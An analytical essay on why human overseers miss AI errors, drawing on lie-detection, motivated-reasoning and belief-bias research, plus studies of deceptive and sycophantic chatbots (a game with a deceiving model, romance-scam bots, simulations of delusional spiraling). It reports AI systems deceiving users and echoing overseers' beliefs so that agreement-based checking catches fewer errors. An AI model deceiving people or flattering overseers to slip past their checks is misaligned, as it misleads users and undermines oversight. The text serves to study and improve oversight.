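Critics of this research object that the lies are trivial and that judges can't check anything. The first objection is only partly fair, because speakers in about 40% of Bond and DePaulo's samples had some special motivation to succeed. Motivation made speakers look more deceptive, but Bond and DePaulo suggest that this need not help judges, because people expect liars to be tormented and anxious, and an honest person who badly needs to be believed can look that way too. However, only 12% of the samples gave judges an incentive to get it right, so the averages are little evidence of how well people detect lies when they have a strong reason to look closely.

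The second complaint is more serious. Bond and DePaulo deliberately left out studies in which judges had training, knew the speaker or used systematic aids. Levine reports that outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the speaker, and instead find out afterwards from a confession or from evidence that contradicts the story. Sanchez describes a 2002 study by Park and colleagues in which most of the lies people had detected were told by friends, partners and relatives, and were discovered hours, weeks or months later. Several later studies confirmed that people detected lies through information other than the speaker's behaviour.

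Such studies cover only lies that people eventually discovered, so they show how detection happens but not how often. Still, people clearly do better when they have more information or a method for judging it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reports accuracy of around 70% for people who use strategic interviewing, systematic analysis of what a speaker said, or simple rules such as counting details. An overseer with a search engine and enough time should exceed the 48% laboratory detection rate, but only if something prompts them to search.

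The way an overseer checks also matters. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who see someone being questioned become more likely to believe that person but no better at judging whether the answers are true. Strategic questions, however, can improve accuracy. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) therefore advises interviewers to investigate before asking questions, so that they can compare the answers with facts. An overseer who only asks a model whether it is sure may become more confident in its answer without gaining any new evidence.

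### From human liars to AI models

AI text lacks the demeanour that people rely on to judge human liars. This may not matter much, because Levine argues that demeanour misleads people about as often as it helps, since some liars seem sincere and some honest people seem shifty. But readers can still form an impression from the writing. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), a meta-analysis of the cues people associate with lying, found a strong correlation (0.59) between seeming incompetent and being judged deceptive. A model that writes fluently seems competent whether or not its facts are right.

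Chatbot users do seem to judge answers by their quality. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 58% of the participants who had noticed false answers said they recognized them by their poor content, and another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. A false answer that is well written and fits the reader's idea of common sense would show neither sign. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

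A model's false statement is also often a mistake rather than a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a model that is wrong about an event because its training data ended too early. An overseer should catch both kinds of error, so the distinction doesn't matter for the detection rate. But it does affect what can trigger suspicion. Looking for a motive won't expose an honest mistake, and a careful questioner may find no sign of evasion. That leaves contradictions and outside warnings, and an error that fits the overseer's beliefs avoids the most important contradiction.

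Overseers can often check what a model says. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes that fact-checking overlaps considerably with lie detection and doesn't require anyone to prove intent. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, treats fact-checking as the gold standard but says that people don't consider whether something is true unless a trigger prompts them. The essay opens with students who used references that an AI had invented. References are among the easiest things to look up, so the students' problem can hardly have been that checking was too difficult.

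A few recent experiments measure how well people detect deceptive AI models. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for a week with partners who followed a romance scam script. The participants didn't know that some of these partners were AI models, and by the end they trusted the AI models more than the human partners. Like Levine's participants with the planted research assistant, they had no particular reason to ask who they were dealing with.

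In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), players of an online game questioned two AI models about a fictional incident, such as a hacked email account, knowing that exactly one model had permission to deceive. They could ask each model up to four questions before deciding which to shut off. In 415 completed games, they picked the deceiver 56.6% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Truth bias can't explain this, because players had to accuse one model and so couldn't believe both. The replies also contained clues. The deceptive model tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful replies, and a simple rule based on these differences identified it 75.6% of the time. Because the incidents were fictional, players had no existing beliefs for the lies to match or contradict and no facts to look up, so the game shows only how well people detect deception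 from dialogue alone.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants had a helpful assistant, which always argued for the right answer, and others had an unhelpful one, which always argued for a wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, participants followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. They evidently couldn't tell from the conversations which kind of assistant they had.

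The questions were difficult (in a preliminary study, people choosing between two answers got only 47% right), so many participants had little knowledge for a false argument to contradict. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their answers. This fits the idea that people need something to compare a claim with to notice that it is wrong. The result doesn't show what confident people do when the assistant agrees with their mistake, which is the case that matters most for congenial errors.

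The feedback result matters for oversight because people who rate AI outputs on questions they can't settle themselves may never learn which of their verdicts were wrong. Adding an AI reviewer may not solve this problem. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models asked to pick out deceptive texts also tend to call them truthful, perhaps because they judge by plausibility. A reviewer that judges this way would be least useful for errors that sound plausible to nearly everyone.

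## Do people examine welcome claims less closely?

Lie detection experiments record verdicts, and people can reach the same verdict after a careful check or none at all. Other psychologists have measured the checking itself, by timing people, counting their objections or recording what information they looked for. Most found that people put more effort into checking unwelcome claims. This is usually called motivated scepticism when people resist what they don't want to be true, and disconfirmation bias when they try to refute what they don't believe.

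Wanting a claim to be true and believing it often go together, but not always. An engineer reviewing an AI's bug fix wants it to work but may have no opinion on whether it does. The rater in the missing-person case believes the 24-hour rule but has no reason to like it. A wrong answer could fit the engineer's wish or the rater's belief, but we may learn little about the rater from an experiment on wishes, or about the engineer from one on beliefs.

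### Timing people and counting their objections

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had people test themselves for a fictitious enzyme deficiency by putting saliva on a strip of paper. They told some people that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, says people waited a lot longer when green would have been good news. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) puts the difference at about 30 seconds, for a test that supposedly took ten seconds to two minutes. People who got the bad result also rated the test as less accurate and were more likely to think of other explanations for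 the result.

Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, until they had reached a firm conclusion. The information on the cards made the student look unintelligent, and people who liked the student turned over more cards than people who disliked the student.

The saliva test is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because someone hoping for a strip to turn green may just be giving it time to change. People who feel well also expect to be healthy, so the bad result was surprising as well as unwelcome, and either could have caused the delay.

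Edwards and Smith studied beliefs that people already held. They propose that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader judges it right away. If it doesn't, the reader deliberately searches memory for something that would undermine it, which takes time and produces mostly objections. The reader then judges the argument based on what they found.

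In the first experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan read short arguments for and against seven positions, such as abolishing the death penalty. The researchers had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier. They told the students to judge only how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with it. On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent significantly longer reading them. Reading an argument took about 12 seconds on average.

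The students then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion wrote more counter-arguments. On the other two issues, executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, there was no reliable difference on any of these measures. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these two issues.

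People who disagree with an argument might just know more about its flaws. To test this, Edwards and Smith recruited 85 students at Brown University who had all scored near the average on a test of knowledge about the death penalty. They gave the students a single argument for abolishing it. Students who opposed abolition wrote an average of 4.0 arguments against it, and those who favoured abolition wrote 1.1. Strong feelings led people to raise more objections to an unwelcome argument, but also to repeat the same objection in different words.

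The reading times are harder to interpret. An unfamiliar argument may take longer to read even if the reader doesn't try to test it, and Edwards and Smith didn't measure how familiar the arguments were. They reply that students who read for longer also tended to list more thoughts. But the students listed those thoughts because an experimenter asked them to, so the lists show which objections they could produce, not necessarily the ones they considered while reading.

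*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that people spent only slightly longer, on average, on political arguments they disagreed with. The gap was larger among people who knew a lot about politics or held strong opinions. Participants also preferred to look for information likely to support their own side. A rater who looked up the missing-person rule this way might search for advice on how long to wait and become more confident in a false belief.

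New preferences can have a similar effect. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) describes two experiments in which researchers induced a preference for a brand, then showed people a message that agreed or conflicted with it. People processed the conflicting message more systematically. Since the researchers had created the preference, years of one-sided reading can't explain the difference.

### When scepticism leads to the right test

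Spending longer on a claim doesn't guarantee finding an error, and people don't agree on what counts as an error in opinions about the death penalty. The Wason selection task, by contrast, has a right answer. In the original version, people see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E, but many add the 4, which can't disprove the rule, and overlook the 7. Usually only about 20% get it right.

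Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave people a reason to want a rule to be false. A questionnaire first classified 44 Cornell University students as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then tested the rule that everyone with high (or, for other students, low) lability in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. When the rule implicated their own type, 11 of 24 students chose the two correct cards, compared with 2 of 20 when it implicated the other type.

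In a second study, 80 students tested stereotypes that one of them had volunteered, in the form "All members of this group have this trait". They could choose any number of cards. Of those who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of everyone else. Group members' presumably greater familiarity with the stereotypes can't explain the result, because they did no better than outsiders when the stereotype was positive.

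Both samples were small, but the second study, unlike the argument studies, included people with little at stake. Students who tested a flattering rule about their own group succeeded 14% of the time. Students who tested a rule about someone else's group succeeded 16% of the time if it was negative and 20% if it was positive. All of these are close to the usual rate. So it seems that wanting to reject a claim made people better at testing it, while wanting to accept one made little difference. Only 14 students tested a flattering rule about their own group, and scores so low had little room to fall, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But if the pattern holds for overseers, they scrutinize welcome outputs as poorly as outputs they have no opinion about, and examine only unwelcome outputs more closely.

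The successful students hadn't learned to reason better, either. Dawson and colleagues doubt that these students would do well on the abstract version afterwards, because they had been thinking that the rule couldn't be right, not that they should look for cases that would break it. Similarly, an overseer who finds a flaw in an unwelcome output may later miss the same flaw in a welcome one.

### A rule for when to stop looking

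Gilovich, who co-wrote the card studies, says that people in effect ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. Nearly any claim has something in its favour, so people soon answer yes to the first question. To answer the second, they have to search through everything that might be wrong with the claim.

In effect, people stop looking for evidence once they reach an acceptable answer, so they search longer when the first answer is unwelcome. Many experiments can't detect this because they give everyone the same evidence. An essay on the website Read the Sequences points out that in ordinary life, people have to work to gather evidence and decide for themselves when they have enough, as they do when looking for a house.

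A simple invented model shows that a stopping rule can affect how often someone detects a false claim. The person examines evidence one piece at a time, accepting the claim once supporting pieces outnumber opposing ones by three and rejecting it once opposing pieces lead by three. If the claim is false and each piece has a 40% chance of seeming to support it, they will reject it 77% of the time. If they start as though they had already seen one supporting piece, that drops to 61%. Even with this head start, requiring a lead of six in either direction would raise the rate to 88%, because a longer search lets the real evidence outweigh the one imaginary piece.

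*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* tested a model of this kind against people's behaviour. Participants gathered evidence about which of two states they were in, one of them more desirable. They reached the desirable conclusion sooner and needed a smaller proportion of the evidence to support it. In the model, this happened partly because people started out leaning towards that conclusion and partly because they gave more weight to evidence for it. Gathering more evidence can correct the initial leaning, but it is much less able to correct the biased weighting, which affects every new piece of evidence and can make the error grow. An overseer who weighs evidence this way could check a welcome output thoroughly and still wrongly accept it.

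Where people look for evidence may matter as much as when they stop looking. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants made an initial choice in a perceptual task and could then gather more information before making a final decision. They sampled more from the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and so tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. Participants spent more time on the option they favoured, which suggests that time is an unreliable measure of scrutiny. A reviewer may spend longer on an agreeable answer because they enjoy it, rather than because they are checking it.

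The preference for good news also depends on a person's state of mind. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* describes an experiment in which participants watched televisions and telephones go by and judged which of the two a factory made. One kind of factory was bad news for them. Participants who felt threatened needed less evidence than others to conclude that they were in the bad factory, but just as much to conclude that they were in the good one. Overseers worried about a dangerous failure might likewise be quicker to believe that one has occurred, although judging factories is very different from reviewing code.

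### Studies that recorded only the verdict

In the best-known experiment on the subject, in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose people who believed that the death penalty deters murder and people who believed that it doesn't. Both groups read about one study that supported deterrence and one that opposed it, along with criticisms of each study and replies to the criticisms. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, and the two groups ended up further apart than they had started. Lord, Ross and Lepper suggested that people accept agreeable evidence at face value and scrutinise the rest, but they didn't measure scrutiny. Edwards and Smith designed their experiments partly to test this explanation. They also point out that the criticisms supplied in the 1979 experiment may have prompted objections that participants wouldn't have thought of themselves.

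Taber and Lodge found the polarisation in their own experiments, but they acknowledge that other researchers have often failed to reproduce it. The tendency to find arguments for one's own side more convincing has been more consistent. It appeared on five of Edwards and Smith's seven issues, and even people with moderate opinions showed it.

Research on belief bias uses syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises to a conclusion, because each one is either valid or invalid. Many people would accept at a glance the argument "All dogs are mammals, and some pets are mammals, so some pets are dogs." Replacing "pets" with "cats" makes the conclusion absurd: "All dogs are mammals, and some cats are mammals, so some cats are dogs." Both arguments have the same invalid form, but the flaw is harder to notice in the first because its conclusion is true.

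In a 2010 signal detection analysis, Dube and colleagues found that a conclusion's believability could be changing only people's threshold for calling an argument "valid", not how carefully they reason about it. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013) found the same among people of lower cognitive ability, but those of higher ability showed more signs that belief affected their reasoning. That would fit a process in which an unbelievable conclusion prompts a search for flaws that only some people are able to carry out.

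Ditto and colleagues (2019) pooled experiments in which people evaluated information that was identical except for whether it supported or challenged their political side. People judged it more favourably when it supported their side, and liberals and conservatives did so to a similar degree. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* likewise concludes that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny science that conflicts with their attitudes. Choosing raters from one political camp is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem. But a less favourable rating could result from a closer reading, a stricter standard or a well-founded doubt, and pooling the ratings doesn't distinguish between these causes.

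In newer work on arguments in general, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) study how prior belief affects the judged quality of an argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper and the 1979 experiment as evidence that prior beliefs drive evaluators' judgements.

### Is it a bias to distrust surprising evidence?

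People who rate a study lower because it contradicts a well-founded belief may be reasoning soundly, as they would be in doubting a bathroom scale that showed a ten-kilogram loss overnight. Edwards and Smith apply this to effort as well as to ratings, with an argument they credit to the philosopher Patrick Maher. Looking for a flaw in an argument takes effort, so it is worth doing only if a flaw is likely, and a flaw is more likely when the conclusion seems improbable. A reader who follows this policy will search unwelcome arguments for flaws and accept the others at face value, as their participants did. Citing a 1993 study by Jonathan Koehler, Edwards and Smith note that scientists behave similarly. An experimenter looks for what went wrong with the procedure when an experiment fails to show a well-established effect, but moves on to the next experiment when the result comes out as predicted.

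This defence has limits, some of which Edwards and Smith acknowledge. It assumes that people formed their original beliefs soundly, which Edwards and Smith doubt for questions such as abortion. It also can't justify counting one objection several times because it came to mind in several wordings. And discounting a contrary study should normally make a person move less towards its conclusion, not further away from it. Polarisation is therefore harder to defend than rating the study poorly, so it matters that polarisation so often fails to replicate.

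In a related criticism, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that political experiments usually change two things at once when they show partisans congenial or uncongenial evidence. The uncongenial evidence is unwelcome to the partisan's side, but it also contradicts what the partisan already believed about the facts. Either could cause a low rating, and only the first involves motivated reasoning. The same objection applies to Edwards and Smith's results, which don't show whether their participants had any motive to protect their beliefs.

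Wishes and prior beliefs are easiest to separate in the card studies. In the first study, chance decided whether a student tested a threatening rule, and few students are likely to have had an opinion on the emotions and lifespans of monks and rabbis. The difference in that study is therefore hard to explain unless students wished the rule to be false. In the second study, students may also have disbelieved the insulting stereotypes, so wish and belief are mixed again. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about which computations underlie motivated reasoning, the subject of *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026).

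The motive behind a false belief matters less to an overseer than to a psychologist, because the belief lets through the same errors whether someone holds it innocently or is keen to protect it. The motive matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since better information might correct an innocent mistake but do little to change a belief that someone wants to keep.

### Too little thinking, or thinking on behalf of one side?

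Pennycook and Rand argue that people believe false political news mostly because they fail to think, rather than because they use their thinking to defend their side. They gave people the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with obvious but wrong answers that a moment's thought can correct. People who scored higher were better at telling false headlines from accurate ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. If people reasoned mainly to defend their side, those with higher scores should have been more likely to believe false headlines that suited their politics.

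Kahan and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in 2017. They showed people figures from a supposed study of gun control. A quick reading of the figures suggested the wrong conclusion, and only comparing proportions gave the right one. People who were good with numbers tended to work out the right answer when it suited their politics, but were more easily misled when the wrong answer suited them. Researchers still dispute how much numerical skill contributes. But a stopping rule predicts this result, because a person who likes the answer from a quick reading has no reason to do the calculation.

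These findings conflict less than they seem to if people think little by default and think more when an answer is unwelcome. Reflective people would then catch more errors of every kind, as Pennycook and Rand found, but could still catch a smaller share of the errors in claims they welcome. This would also explain why several of these asymmetries are larger among capable people. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable participants showed a bigger gap in reading time, and Trippas, Handley and Verde found more signs of motivated reasoning in people of higher cognitive ability. Hiring more capable overseers might raise the overall detection rate but widen the gap between errors in welcome claims and other errors.

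Asking people to care about accuracy should generally help too. Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with accuracy goals put in more effort and process information more deeply. However, Dawson and colleagues note that paying people for correct answers does little to improve their performance on the card task. Those people wanted to be right but had no particular reason to look for the case that would prove the rule wrong. An instruction to consider the opposite at least directs their attention to that case.

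### Effort, standards and prior beliefs

The table sorts the evidence by the three explanations of a missed error: (a) less scrutiny, (b) a lower standard of evidence and (c) correct use of a good prior belief.

| | What differed between claims | What the researchers measured | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto and Lopez | Whether the result was welcome | Waiting time, cards turned over | (a), though surprise may have contributed |
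| Edwards and Smith | Fit with prior belief | Reading time, objections, ratings | (a), possibly justified by (c) |
| Taber and Lodge | Fit with prior attitude | Reading time, thoughts, choice of information | (a), weakly on time and better on search |
| Dawson and colleagues | Whether the rule was threatening | Choice of the correct test | (a), with more scrutiny than usual for threats |
| *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* | Whether the conclusion was desirable | When people stopped, and on what evidence | (a) and (b) together |
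| Belief bias in syllogisms | Whether the conclusion was believable | Verdicts on valid and invalid arguments | Mostly (b) or (c), with some signs of (a) |
| Lord, Ross and Lepper; partisan bias | Fit with a person's side | Ratings | Any of the three |

The case for (a) is fairly good because it rests on several methods with different weaknesses. But the stopping rule makes the line between (a) and (b) less sharp than the definitions suggest. A person who needs less evidence for a welcome conclusion will also stop looking sooner, so the lower bar causes the reduced effort. Making that person look for longer would help if the lower bar were the only problem, but it would help less if they also gave too much weight to supporting evidence.

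Explanation (c) is the hardest to assess, because it depends on how often people's beliefs are right. Edwards and Smith chose moral and political questions on which students were evenly divided, and nobody can score an opinion on the death penalty as correct, so their participants may have been saving effort sensibly or carelessly. On matters of fact, a developer can measure how often raters' beliefs are right by asking them questions with known answers before showing them any output.

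## When it is reasonable to check agreement less, and when it is not

How much agreement should count in an output's favour depends on how often the overseer is right and on how the model arrives at its answers. In an invented example, an overseer and a model answer 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. The overseer's prior belief is right 70% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (630 questions) or both are wrong (30), so 30 of the 660 agreeing answers are errors, or 4.5%. They disagree on the other 340, and the model is wrong on 70 of those, or 21%. Checking an answer the overseer disagrees with is therefore more than four times as likely to find an error as checking one they agree with, so an overseer who can't check everything should start with the disagreements.

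Suppose the overseer checks 80% of the disagreeing answers and 20% of the agreeing ones, and every check is correct. That takes 404 checks and catches 62 of the 100 errors. The same number of checks spread at random would catch about 40. The overseer misses 24 of the 30 errors in agreeing answers, but fewer errors get through overall than with random checking.

This policy works only if the overseer is right more often than not. On questions that people commonly get wrong, the overseer might be right only 30% of the time. The overseer and the AI would then agree on 340 answers, including 70 errors, and disagree on 660, including 30 errors. Checking disagreements first would be the wrong policy here, because the answers they agree on are more likely to be wrong.

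### A model that echoes the overseer

Now suppose the overseer is again right 70% of the time, but the model repeats the overseer's belief on a random half of the questions. On those 500 questions, it always agrees and is wrong 150 times, as often as the overseer. It answers the other 500 independently, as before.

| Per 1,000 answers | Independent model | Model that echoes half the time |
|---|---|---|
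| Agreeing answers | 660, with 30 errors | 830, with 165 errors |
| Disagreeing answers | 340, with 70 errors | 170, with 35 errors |
| Total errors | 100 | 200 |
| Answers checked | 404 | 302 |
| Errors caught | 62 | 61 |
| Errors missed | 38 | 139 |

The model makes twice as many errors, but the overseer does a quarter less checking and catches one fewer error than before. The disagreeing answers don't reveal the problem, because their error rate is 21% in both cases. The change shows up only among the agreeing answers, where the overseer used to find about 6 errors in 132 checks and now finds 33 in 166. An overseer who kept a single tally of errors would miss this, and one who never checked agreeing answers couldn't detect it.

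The likelihood ratio of agreement explains what has changed. It compares how often the overseer agrees with correct outputs and with wrong ones:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{output correct})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{output wrong})}$$

With the independent model, the overseer agrees with 70% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.3. With the echoing model, the figures are 83.1% and 82.5%, a ratio of about 1.0, so agreement no longer helps the overseer decide what to check. Even if the model echoes only one answer in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

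The overseer may also want to know whether the model's agreement supports their own belief. It does so only to the extent that the model would have disagreed had the overseer been wrong, so agreement from a model that always echoed would be no evidence at all. The independent model agrees 90% of the time when the overseer is right and 10% of the time when the overseer is wrong, so its agreement should raise the overseer's confidence from 70% to 95%. The echoing model agrees 95% of the time when the overseer is right and 55% of the time when the overseer is wrong, so its agreement justifies a confidence of only 80%. An overseer who doesn't know about the echoing will be 95% sure of answers that are wrong one time in five.

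Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) makes the same point about laypeople who count how many experts support a view. A guru's blind followers add no evidence for what the guru says, however many there are. Even someone who adopts the guru's opinions only 40% or 80% of the time adds no evidence if they are as likely to do so when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. A second person's agreement does add evidence if they reached the view separately, or heard the first person's reasons and tested them against possible objections. So a model that knows the overseer's view can still offer useful agreement, provided it would have noticed a mistake.

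In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower's choice of a good guru might provide some evidence. But that wouldn't help here, since an echoing model repeats whichever overseer it is working with.

### Why more agreement looks like good news

Another sign, visible without any checking, is that the rate of agreement rises from 66% to 83%. Someone who is right 70% of the time should find this suspicious, because even a perfect model would agree with them only 70% of the time. But few people know how often they are right. An overseer who still believed the model was independent and 90% accurate would infer from the new rate that they themselves were right 91% of the time.

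Economists have modelled a similar mistake in how people learn which news sources to trust (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024, *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*). In their model, people never find out the truth, so they judge each source by how well it matches their own reasoning, which they assume is unbiased. If their reasoning is slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much and unbiased ones too little, and may also become overconfident in their own judgement. The effect can be large for people whose reasoning is unreliable, because they expect even an excellent source to match their conclusions only loosely, and so take a little extra agreement as a sign of great accuracy. Overseers who judge work beyond their expertise, without learning the right answers, are in much the same position.

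### Shared mistakes without flattery

A model can also make the same mistakes as the overseer even when it has no information about the overseer's views. The rater in the missing-person case may have learned the 24-hour rule from the same kind of stories the model was trained on.

The independent model makes 100 errors, 30 of them on questions that the overseer also gets wrong. If the number of shared errors rises to 75 while the total stays at 100, the model is wrong on 75 of the 750 answers where the two agree and on 25 of the 250 where they disagree. The error rate is 10% in both groups, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The overseer's policy now catches 35 errors instead of 62, and the overseer may conclude that the model has improved, although it makes as many errors as before.

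It doesn't take an extreme overlap to do this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of language models with a standard formula that also applies to an overseer and a model:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 30% and 10%, a correlation of about 0.33 produces the 75 shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of models on false claims, so 0.33 is plausible, though the errors of people and models may not be correlated to the same degree.

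There is some evidence that models make the same mistakes as people. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had already answered. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that erred at random would pick the most popular wrong answer among students a third of the time. When the models erred, they picked it about half the time, and the larger ones picked it up to 59% of the time. The models weren't told what any student believed, so flattery can't be the reason. But the study compared which wrong answers models and students chose, not whether they got the same questions wrong, so it doesn't provide the correlation required for the formula.

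A second AI reviewer may be less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families helped only slightly. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families.

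A model sometimes has good reason to adopt the overseer's view. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that users who state their beliefs give the model new information, which it may weigh as evidence. If the model alone would be right about a question 60% of the time and the overseer 70%, deferring makes the model more accurate. But an overseer who takes the model's agreement as confirmation counts their own belief twice. So removing flattery would not be enough to make agreement informative.

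### True examples that can't expose a mistake

So far the model has only given answers. It can also supply evidence, and Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how evidence chosen to fit a person's belief can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Their user has seen some data, $d_0$, and tells a chatbot a hypothesis, naming each possible one with a probability equal to their confidence in it. An unbiased chatbot would reply with a new example drawn from the world, and over many replies the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead replies with an example, $d_1$, that it generates as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user takes it for an ordinary example and updates by Bayes' theorem. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have named and the examples they might have received, the user's confidence in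 any hypothesis $h$ stays where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The examples come from the user's own beliefs, so on average they can't bring those beliefs closer to the truth. But a user who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis will grow more confident in it. This happens even without confirmation bias if the user makes a false assumption about where the examples come from.

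To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 game with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might next see 8-10-12. That sequence fits both the guess and the real rule, so the person can't use it to tell which is correct.

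| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants but gave it no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to be what held people back. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses.

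The gap between 5.9% and 29.5% came from an exploratory comparison. The planned comparison between confirming and contradicting sequences showed a smaller difference in discovery, which could have been due to chance, but a clear difference in confidence. People in the random condition were more likely to drop out before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming condition). This can't explain the fall in confidence, because average confidence in that condition would still have dropped by more than 30 points even if everyone who dropped out had gone from 0 to 100.

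The experiment suggests that checking may fail if the overseer relies on the model for evidence. A rater who mentioned the 24-hour rule and then asked for examples of police advice on missing persons might get only cases in which a family happened to wait a day. The experiment doesn't show whether agreement makes people check less, because participants couldn't propose sequences of their own.

### Can a chatbot mislead an ideal reasoner?

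Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate longer conversations. A user starts out undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. In each round:

1. The user voices one of the two hypotheses, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
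3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$ it says whatever best supports the user's stated view, whether true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when $\pi$ was 0.1, and in half the conversations when $\pi$ was 1. Chatbots that made up random claims, regardless of the user's view, did less damage.

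Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The arithmetic of step 2 shows why. An impartial chatbot reports a fact favouring the falsehood 40% of the time. But at least one of the two facts favours the falsehood 64% of the time, so a chatbot looking for such a fact can usually find one.

Warning users also helped, but it did not solve the problem. Informed users knew how the chatbot might behave and estimated $\pi$ during the conversation. False certainty became much rarer, but was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery was obvious enough for users to discount it. Informed users had more trouble with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made things up, perhaps because selection is harder to detect.

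How far this result applies to overseers depends on its assumptions. The user in the basic version calculates ideally but is wrong about the chatbot. The result doesn't depend entirely on that error, as the informed users show. A more important restriction is that the user hears from nobody else. Each of the chatbot's messages shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, so going from 50% to 99% takes twelve more messages on one side than the other. A single independent source that is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of nine, as much as five or six messages. Consulting one early would make a spiral much less likely. A user who is already 99% sure of a falsehood has little reason to consult anyone, though one such source would reduce their confidence to 92% and a second to 55%.

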